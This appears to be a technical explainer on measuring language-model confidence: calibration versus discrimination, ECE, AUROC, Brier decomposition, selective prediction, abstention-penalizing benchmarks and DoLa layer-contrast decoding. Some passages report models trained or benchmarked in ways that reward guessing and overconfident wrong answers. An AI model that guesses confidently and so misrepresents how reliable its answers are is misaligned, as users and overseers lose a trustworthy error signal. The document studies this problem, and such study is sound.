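# Interventions that raise a language model's accuracy while making its confidence less informative

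## Accuracy, confidence and the error signal

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and in doing so produces numbers that can be used to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Developers can get more right answers out of a model by changing how it picks its tokens, adjusting its internal activations while it runs, rewording the prompt, or training it further. Any such change is an *intervention*. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Confidence* is a number attached to a single answer, meant to show how likely that answer is to be right. The *error signal* is the information that confidence gives about which answers are wrong.

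Some interventions raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence a worse signal of error. Users see fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain look much more like right answers. Judging whether an intervention has had this effect requires knowing where the confidence comes from.

### From scores to an answer

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so token *i* with logit zᵢ gets the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia, and only three tokens have logits high enough to matter: Canberra with 5, Sydney with 3 and Melbourne with 2. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

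Next, the decoding procedure picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The system adds the token to the text, the model computes new logits for the next position, and the process repeats until the model emits an end marker. Before each choice, many systems divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. Canberra's probability falls from 84% to 63% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 98% at 0.5, but Canberra remains the most probable token in both cases.

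The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 90% each give 73%. Longer answers therefore get lower probabilities just because they are long. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *n*-th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens.

### Four ways to read the confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is *token probability*, which uses the numbers just described. It works well on multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the entire answer, but free text is harder. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These mean the same thing but split the probability, so the probability of any one string understates the model's confidence in the answer.

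*Stated confidence* (also called verbalized confidence) is a number or phrase the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80% sure". Anyone who can prompt the model can get it, but it is generated text, and no built-in mechanism makes it match the probabilities behind the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a hybrid called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the token probability of "true" as the confidence.

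*Sampling agreement* measures confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. If seven out of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to shorten each long answer before counting. Semantic entropy, a variant, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

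The last reading is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of a right answer as σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are weights fitted on questions that researchers have already marked, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe requires access to the model's activations, and it may work less well on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar classifier, also adjusting the model itself, to predict which questions the model could answer. After training on trivia alone, it separated answerable questions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, but 0.606 on a task of completing the last word of a passage. (AUROC is the chance that a random right answer, or in this test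 a random answerable question, has higher confidence than a random wrong or unanswerable one; 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.)

These readings can differ widely on the same model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared three of them on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that got 57.2% of the test questions right. Stated confidence was at the top of its scale 97.7% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.554, which is close to useless. The spread of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe had one of 0.805. The model's activations therefore held a fair amount of information about its errors, but its stated confidence reflected almost none of it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) is consistent with this result. Across the models and datasets in that study, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before any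 training, and a probe's reading had a correlation of 0.73 after training. Both the training and the type of reading changed between the two figures, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Sampling agreement is often the best confidence signal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it has roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it sorts questions into groups whose accuracy differs more, but takes about ten times the computation. On small sets of 50 hard questions each, however, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found no measure that was safe to use alone for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

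An intervention can therefore make one measure of confidence less informative while leaving another intact. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. In most of the model families, the further training concentrated nearly all the token probability on one option, which made token probability much less useful as a measure of confidence. The instruction-trained models' stated confidence had no meaningful relation to correctness. But when the team sampled ten answers to each question from these models, the frequency of an answer tracked its correctness well.

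Müller and colleagues' results don't show whether training affects sampling agreement, because they did not sample the base models. Nakkiran and colleagues did, and found that sampling agreement matched accuracy reliably in base models but no longer did after instruction training with reinforcement learning. The effect of training also depends on the question format. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with and without instruction training. On multiple-choice questions, many measures computed from token probabilities matched accuracy less well after the training, but on open-ended questions some matched it better. A claim that an intervention "hurts confidence" therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured and on what kind of question.

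### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two senses. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination*, the only one of the two that helps anyone find the errors, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong, so a person with time to check 40 answers can do no better than pick them at random, which would catch 12 errors on average. Suppose a second model also gets 70 right, but gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but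 a person who checks the 40 low-confidence answers catches 27 of the 30 errors. The two models have the same accuracy and calibration, but AUROC is 0.5 for the first and about 0.86 for the second.

Confidence can also be badly calibrated but still rank answers well. Suppose the better model gave 99% and 90% in place of 95% and 32.5%. The numbers would be badly wrong, but the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same. Someone with a few hundred marked answers could learn that "90%" from this model means about one in three, and adjust for it. The same adjustment can't fix a model that gives 70% to everything, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

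Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination, which AUROC measures, deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want a calibration score beside every benchmark result. They regard AUROC as less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would put discrimination first. They reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, well short of cleanly separating right answers from wrong ones, even though other studies had obtained good calibration from similar models. For the error signal, Yona and colleagues' position seems stronger, because a perfectly calibrated model can still give no indication of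 which answers are wrong. Calibration matters when someone needs the number itself, for instance to decide whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable.

### Early evidence

Some image classifiers have become more accurate while their confidence became less reliable. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old classifier of 5 layers with a modern one of 110 layers on a standard set of small photographs. The modern network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 16.53%, against 4.85% for the old one. During part of one modern network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities fitted those images worse. Guo and colleagues wrote that the network had gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". But four years later,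 *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated.

Findings on the calibration of language models also went back and forth. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found poor calibration on question answering in three models, including GPT-2. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported good calibration on multiple-choice questions for base models of up to 52 billion parameters, provided the prompt listed the options by letter. They also briefly examined a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It appeared badly overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The best-known plot in this literature is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical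 Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training (the further training that follows pre-training on text) and 0.074 after it.

For GPT-4, OpenAI reported calibration but not discrimination, so the ranking of right answers over wrong ones may have survived post-training. The result therefore doesn't prove that post-training destroys a model's ability to recognize its own errors, although people often cite it as proof. Also, the large accuracy gain that OpenAI credited to post-training was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the calibration figures come from MMLU.

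### How accuracy and confidence come apart

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Confidence depends on that answer's probability, which can change a lot while the answer stays first, as Canberra's did between 63% and 98%. A small change can also correct a wrong answer. If Sydney's logit is 4.0 and Canberra's is 3.9, raising Canberra's by 0.2 puts it first. An intervention can therefore shift the probabilities on every question in the test, while its entire accuracy gain comes from a few questions where the top logits were close.

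The information lost depends on how the intervention shifts the logits. If it scales up all the logits by the same factor, confidence rises across the board and calibration suffers, but with two options per question, the ranking of questions by confidence stays the same. With more options, the order of some questions can change. The overconfidence that Kadavath and colleagues removed with a single temperature was largely of this kind. Uneven shifts do more harm. If an intervention raised the better of the two 70% models above to 73 correct answers out of 100 but also raised its confidence to 99% on every question, it would make three fewer errors, but its confidence would no longer help identify the remaining 27.

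A base model's confidence carries an error signal because pre-training rewards accurate probabilities. It penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from its top answers, and that long training should find such an easy improvement. Their argument requires that the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest, but their experiments support its main predictions. Guo and colleagues found that the same type of penalty produced overconfidence in image classifiers. Those networks already classified nearly all their training images correctly, so they could lower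 the penalty further only by becoming more confident. A base model plausibly has less room to do this, because its training text is far too large to fit that closely. When developers then switch to an objective that scores only whether the final answer is right or pleasing, training no longer rewards accurate probabilities.

### Who relies on the signal

People who read a model's answers rely on its confidence, often without thinking of it as a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which users tended to act on wrong answers that sounded sure and to double-check right ones that sounded hesitant. These users see only the text, so if an intervention makes every answer sound equally sure, token probabilities that still track correctness don't help them.

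Software can use the other readings. Müller and colleagues suggest that a system can flag a doubtful answer, withhold it, or pass the question to a larger model, a document search or a human reviewer. Yona and colleagues give confidence a larger role in agents, which are models that take actions and call tools by themselves. They say it should determine when an agent runs a search and how much weight it gives a retrieved document that conflicts with the answer it would have given without one. Researchers also rely on confidence when they use one model to grade another or filter training data by how sure a model was. An overconfident model used in these ways passes its errors on to the next model.

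Developers nevertheless publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores for each but no calibration figures.

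## Measuring accuracy and the error signal together

An intervention can change a model's answers and its confidence at the same time, and most measures of confidence also change when only accuracy changes. No single number separates the two effects, so a researcher needs several measures, taken on the same questions before and after the intervention.

To see how the measures behave, suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A has high confidence in 700 answers and gets 660 of them right. It has low confidence in the other 300 and gets 140 right, for a total of 800. Model B gets 830 right but has the same confidence in every answer. B could be A after an intervention that raised accuracy by three percentage points and removed the difference between the two confidence levels. Suppose also that both models are perfectly calibrated, so A's confidence levels are 94.3% and 46.7%,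 and B's is 83%.

### Calibration error and ranking

To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. If bin *k* holds nₖ of the N answers, with average confidence pₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − pₖ|

Both A and B have an ECE of 0, so anyone who looked only at accuracy and ECE would prefer B. ECE also depends on the bins. If confidence is 10 points too high for half the answers in a bin and 10 points too low for the other half, the gaps cancel and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

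In AUROC, a tie between a right answer and a wrong one counts half:

AUROC = P(right answer higher) + ½ · P(tie)

Model A has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 660 × 160 = 105,600 of them, the right answer is in the high band and the wrong one is in the low band. In another 48,800, both answers are in the same band. Each of these ties counts as half, which adds 24,400. Model A's AUROC is therefore 130,000 / 160,000, or 0.81. Every pair in model B is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50.

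AUROC requires each answer to be either right or wrong. Summaries and translations get scores on a scale, so researchers have to choose a cutoff before they can use it. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues object that this choice has been fairly arbitrary and makes results from different papers impossible to compare.

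### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence pᵢ in an answer and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Model A scores 0.112 and model B 0.141, so A comes out ahead despite its 30 extra errors.

Splitting the score into parts explains why. Take a group of answers that share one confidence level pₖ and have accuracy aₖ. Their average squared gap is (pₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). The squared term is the group's miscalibration. The other term remains even with perfect calibration, because a group with 47% accuracy contains both right and wrong answers. Averaged over all groups, that remainder equals a(1 − a), where *a* is the overall accuracy, minus the variance of the groups' accuracies. So

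Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Statisticians call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite the name, a high reliability value is bad. Resolution is high when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, and high resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. The sum is 0 − 0.048 + 0.160 for model A and 0 − 0 + 0.141 for model B. Going from A to B improves the uncertainty term by 0.019 but loses all 0.048 of the resolution.

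A larger accuracy gain would hide that loss. A calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence gets a better Brier score than model A once its accuracy exceeds about 87%. At 90% accuracy it would score 0.090, although its confidence would not help distinguish its 100 errors from its right answers. Model A makes 200 errors, but only 40 of them have high confidence.

### Risk, coverage and rejection

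In selective prediction, a system answers only when confidence reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains or passes the question on. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage(τ) = answers with confidence ≥ τ / all questions

selective risk(τ) = wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ / answers with confidence ≥ τ

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold as an operator would, by fixing a target error rate and finding the most permissive threshold that meets it on a held-out set of graded answers. They then check the error rate on new questions.

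Model A has a selective risk of 5.7% at 70% coverage and 20% at full coverage. Model B's risk is 17% at any coverage, because its confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the system chooses at random which questions to answer within a confidence band, A has the lower risk up to a coverage of about 92%, and B has the lower risk above that.

The area under the curve condenses it into one number, but the area also depends on accuracy. Phillips and colleagues therefore subtract the area that an ideal ranking would leave, one that abstains on every wrong answer before it abstains on any right one. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) goes a step further and puts the result on a fixed scale. It uses the average quality of the answers kept, and in the form that Vashurin and colleagues give it is

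PRR = (area for the model's ranking − area for a random ranking) / (area for the ideal ranking − area for a random ranking)

A PRR of 1 means an ideal ranking, and 0 means a random one. If quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A has a PRR of 0.67 and B has a PRR of 0. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works for summaries and translations without a cutoff between good and bad outputs.

PRR values from different papers may not be comparable. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) gives the formula as the model's area divided by the ideal area, with no random baseline. That formula would give the uninformative model B a score of 0.84 and model A a score of 0.94. But the paper reports some negative PRRs, which a ratio of two positive areas can't produce, so the software used probably subtracted the baseline.

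The curve also shows how low a threshold can bring the error rate, which AUROC does not. Model A's AUROC of 0.81 is typical of good published results, but no threshold brings its selective risk below 5.7%, because 40 of its errors have the highest confidence it ever gives. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit with Ministral 8B, a small open model, on biomedical questions. When they measured confidence by token probability or semantic entropy, the system couldn't reach an error rate of 15% and still answer a useful share of the questions. Thresholds tuned to strict targets let through far more errors than intended.

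Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers a model must discard to reduce its errors when its confidence ranks answers imperfectly. Their simulated model was well calibrated, got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They recommend publishing the whole tradeoff curve, since neither ECE nor AUROC shows how many right answers would be lost at a given error target.

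### Two misleading changes

Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall even when a model's confidence becomes no more informative. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right, so its ECE is 0.25. If an intervention raises accuracy to 80% and leaves the confidence at 95%, the ECE drops to 0.15. Researchers could truthfully report that both accuracy and calibration improved, even though the confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

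The same arithmetic can hide a real loss in the error signal. For example, an overconfident version of model A that gives 99% and 90% in its two bands would have an ECE of 0.16. If an intervention then produces B's answers, all with 95% confidence, the ECE improves to 0.12 while the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.50. Average confidence is a simple check. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so if average confidence hasn't changed, the whole improvement in ECE comes from accuracy.

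AUROC can mislead in the opposite direction, by falling when no harm has occurred. Let model C be model A with 100 of its low-confidence errors corrected. The high band still has 660 right answers out of 700, and the low band now has 240 out of 300. Suppose that C is also perfectly calibrated, so that its confidence in the low band has risen from 46.7% to 80%, still below the 94.3% of the high band. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.67:

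| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.141 | 0.086 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0 | 0.004 |
| PRR | 0.67 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 5.7% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Errors with high confidence | 40 | all 170 at one level | 40 |

Someone who trusts the high-confidence answers and checks the rest is no worse off with C than with A. The same 40 errors go unchecked, and the other 300 answers contain fewer mistakes. AUROC falls because the intervention removed errors that were easy to spot, so a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to spot. PRR and resolution fall for the same reason, so a drop in any of the three doesn't by itself show that an intervention damaged the error signal. B's AUROC also fell, but because some errors that had been easy to spot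 became hard to spot.

### Comparing a model before and after

A sound comparison starts by giving both versions of the model the same questions in the same format and marking their answers the same way. OpenAI's GPT-4 figures did not meet this standard.

If the same questions are used before and after the intervention, a researcher can sort the errors into those it fixed, kept and introduced, and record how confident the model was in each answer both times. Going from A to C, the intervention fixed 100 low-confidence errors, left the other 100 at the same place in the confidence ranking, and added none. Going from A to B, the net gain of 30 could be 30 errors fixed and none added, or 80 fixed and 50 added. New errors with high confidence are the worst outcome, because they mislead any user who relied on the old model's confident answers to those questions. Old errors that move up among the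 confident answers are also a loss. The researcher should also record the confidence of the right answers, because a wrong answer becomes harder to find only if its confidence rises relative to theirs.

The next measure is selective risk at a fixed coverage, or coverage at a fixed risk. If a user accepts a 10% error rate, model A can answer about 77% of the questions, model B none and model C all of them. Yona and colleagues argue for comparing models at a fixed error rate because many methods said to reduce hallucinations (fluent but false statements) only make the model decline more often. Declining more often moves the model along its existing tradeoff between errors and coverage, whereas a better error signal would let it answer more questions at the same error rate.

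Before comparing Brier scores, researchers should recalibrate both versions with the same method on held-out questions, then compute the scores on other questions. Suppose model C kept A's confidence of 46.7% on its low band, where it now gets 80% right. Its Brier score would be 0.119, worse than A's 0.112, although it makes half as many errors. The ranking of its answers would be intact, but its confidence on that band would be too low. Vashurin and colleagues developed two recalibration methods for this. One replaces each confidence with the average quality in its bin, which can change the order of the answers. The other fits a rising curve (isotonic regression), which preserves the order, so it is safer when ranking also matters.

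The researcher then needs to repeat these measurements with several confidence measures. In Phillips and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.813 for a probe of the model's activations. For Qwen3 4B, the probe did better, with 0.888 against 0.844. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that all the samples agreed. The probe still gave many of the wrong ones a higher risk score. A study that tested only semantic entropy would have underestimated how much information about errors Qwen's activations contained.

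Answer length complicates comparisons between readings. In Vashurin and colleagues' pooled results from two open models, the PRR of plain sequence probability was 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. A measure of agreement between samples had nearly the same PRR at both lengths, 0.64 and 0.63. The long and short outputs came from different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But if an intervention makes a model write longer answers, a drop in the PRR of sequence probability may be due to the added length rather than a lost ability to recognise errors.

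Some test questions should be of a kind not used to choose the intervention, train the probe or fit the recalibration. Yona and colleagues also want tests on ordinary tasks. They warn that a model tuned to decline questions about obscure facts often becomes evasive about well-known ones, or less helpful with reasoning and code.

Finally, each difference needs a confidence interval that accounts for both versions having answered the same questions. If A and B had each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the three-point accuracy gain from A to B would run from −0.4 to 6.4 points, which includes zero. If both answered the same 1,000 questions, and B corrected 80 of A's errors but made 50 new ones, the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2. For AUROC, PRR and selective risk, the bootstrap gives an interval without a special formula. The researcher draws 1,000 questions at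 random with replacement, computes the difference between the two versions on that draw, repeats this many times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

These intervals can be wide. Hashimoto and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap draws to estimate how much each PRR would vary. With PRR multiplied by 100, the standard deviation was mostly below 1 point on TriviaQA, but between about 5 and 10 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A gap between two methods on HumanEval would therefore have to be large to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

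### Scoring that penalizes wrong answers

All these measures require a confidence value for every answer. A test can instead look at when a model chooses to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a scoring rule in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that would be right with probability *p* can expect

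p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only if *p* exceeds *t*, so answering pays only above confidence *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

At a threshold of zero, the rule doesn't penalize wrong answers and becomes ordinary accuracy, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who use such scores to choose models end up favoring models that guess.

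OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate. But if a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

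Telling the model how errors will be scored matters as much as the penalty itself. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the newer model became more accurate than o4-mini once the questions stated how errors would count. Its lower accuracy had apparently come from declining to guess, not from knowing less. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected it.

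Varying the threshold tests confidence over its whole range rather than at one point, and the result is related to the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If a model with confidence *p* answers whenever *t* is below *p*, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is p·y + (1 − p²)/2, where *y* is 1 if its answer would be right and 0 if not. This equals (1 + y − (p − y)²)/2, so the average over a whole test is (1 + accuracy − Brier score)/2. A developer can in principle measure confidence this way without asking the model for a number, provided the model follows the stated rule. Which of models A and B scores higher at a particular threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized.

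### What a guessing rate measures

The best-known current test that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without search or other tools. The original prompt instructed them to answer only if confident and stated that abstaining was better than being wrong, but it gave no confidence threshold.

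The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 times the number of right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions. A wrong answer thus costs as much as a right one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures guessing:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, all at the highest effort setting. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind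 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's models guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top AA-Omniscience score at its release in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) gives the model's hallucination rate as 11%, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates give some indication of how readily a model guesses, but they don't measure calibration. Model B is perfectly calibrated. If it answers every question, as it should when an error loses 1 point and its confidence is 83%, all 170 of its failures are wrong answers and its hallucination rate is 100%. A model that abstains on everything has a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have ranked fourth of 36 on the Omniscience Index in the original test, with a score of zero. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *All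 evaluations* is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. To reach 1%, a model has to abstain, or give a partly right answer, on nearly every question it doesn't get right.

The rate also changes with a model's willingness to answer, even if its confidence stays the same and is therefore just as informative. Model A's rate is 100% if it answers everything. If it abstains on the 300 questions where its confidence is low, the rate is 40 out of 340, or 12%.

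Learning new facts can also raise the rate. Suppose model A abstains on those 300 questions, and further training then teaches it to answer 200 of them correctly. It still makes 40 errors, but now out of 140 failures, so the rate rises from 12% to 29%. The same effect lowered model C's AUROC. The increase from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon could have this harmless cause, or Carbon could be guessing more. Distinguishing the two would require the number of wrong answers and abstentions for each model. Rating either model's calibration would also require its confidence in the answers it gave.

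## Contrasting a model's layers during decoding

Contrastive decoding compares next-token predictions from a stronger and a weaker source, and favours tokens that the stronger source rates more highly than the weaker one does. In the original version (Li and colleagues, 2022), the weaker predictions come from a smaller model. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", takes them from an earlier layer of the same model, so it needs no second model and no training. It leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the probabilities from which the model picks tokens, which are also the probabilities people use to measure the model's confidence.

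### How DoLa picks a token

A language model computes its logits through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B, the smallest of the four LLaMA models that Chuang and colleagues tested). Each layer adds to the values in a list of activations, and after the last layer, a matrix called the vocabulary head turns the activations into logits. DoLa relies on the idea that early layers mostly settle grammar, while later layers supply more of the facts. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State. Seattle is plausible from early on, and its probability stays about level from layer to layer, while the probability of the right answer, Olympia, rises in the later layers.

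Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 48%, Olympia 40% and every other token 2% or less. Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa first applies the vocabulary head to the activations of earlier layers too, which gives each of those layers its own next-token probabilities. These early predictions are rough because the head was trained only on the last layer. *Tuned lens*, a variant described in *What do your logits know?* (2026), learns a correction for each layer that makes the early predictions better calibrated, but DoLa uses the uncorrected ones.

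Next, DoLa chooses the layer to contrast with. It takes the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, in the hope that the relevant facts come in after it. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* with average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p·log(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log(q/m)

which is zero if they are identical. The choice can change with every token. To save time, DoLa considers only even-numbered layers within a range that the developer has picked on validation questions. For LLaMA-7B the range was either the lower or the upper half of the stack. The upper half worked better for short factual answers, the lower half for long passages and reasoning.

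A plausibility cut-off then removes every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's. In the example the cut-off is 4.8%, so only Seattle and Olympia remain. Without the cut-off, a nonsense token whose probability rose a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, would outscore both.

For the surviving tokens, DoLa takes the logarithm of the final probability divided by the early one, and applies softmax to the results. If q_N(x) is the final layer's probability for token *x* and q_M(x) is the contrast layer's, the new probability is

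p̂(x) = [q_N(x)/q_M(x)] / Σᵧ [q_N(y)/q_M(y)]

where the sum runs over the survivors. Say the contrast layer gave Seattle 45% and Olympia 5%. Seattle's ratio is then 1.07 and Olympia's is 8, so Olympia gets 88% and DoLa writes the right answer. Because DoLa sometimes made the models repeat themselves, Chuang and colleagues added a standard penalty of 1.2 on tokens that had already appeared. The whole procedure slowed decoding by between 1% and 8%.

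SLED (self-logits evolution decoding), a later method by Zhang and colleagues, also compares the final layer with earlier ones. As Hashimoto and colleagues describe it, SLED uses the comparison to estimate which tokens the model's knowledge supports, then moves the final logits part of the way towards that estimate, in a step similar to gradient descent. One setting controls how many of the top tokens are included, and another controls how far the logits move.

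### What the new probability measures

Olympia's 88% does not mean that the model is 88% sure. If two tokens *a* and *b* survive the cut-off, the formula for p̂ gives

p̂(a)/p̂(b) = [q_N(a)/q_N(b)] ÷ [q_M(a)/q_M(b)]

DoLa divides the final odds by the early odds. In Bayes' rule, dividing posterior odds by prior odds likewise gives the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly new evidence favours one claim over another. A claim can gain strong support and remain doubtful because it was very unlikely before, or gain little support and remain nearly certain. DoLa's probability similarly measures how far the later layers moved the model towards an answer, not how likely the answer already was at the early layer.

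This can reverse the ranking of two answers. Consider two questions, each with a top answer and one rival:

| | Question 1: answer / rival | Question 2: answer / rival |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| Final layer | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Final ÷ early | 1.06 / 0.67 | 3.00 / 0.50 |
| After softmax | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.14 |

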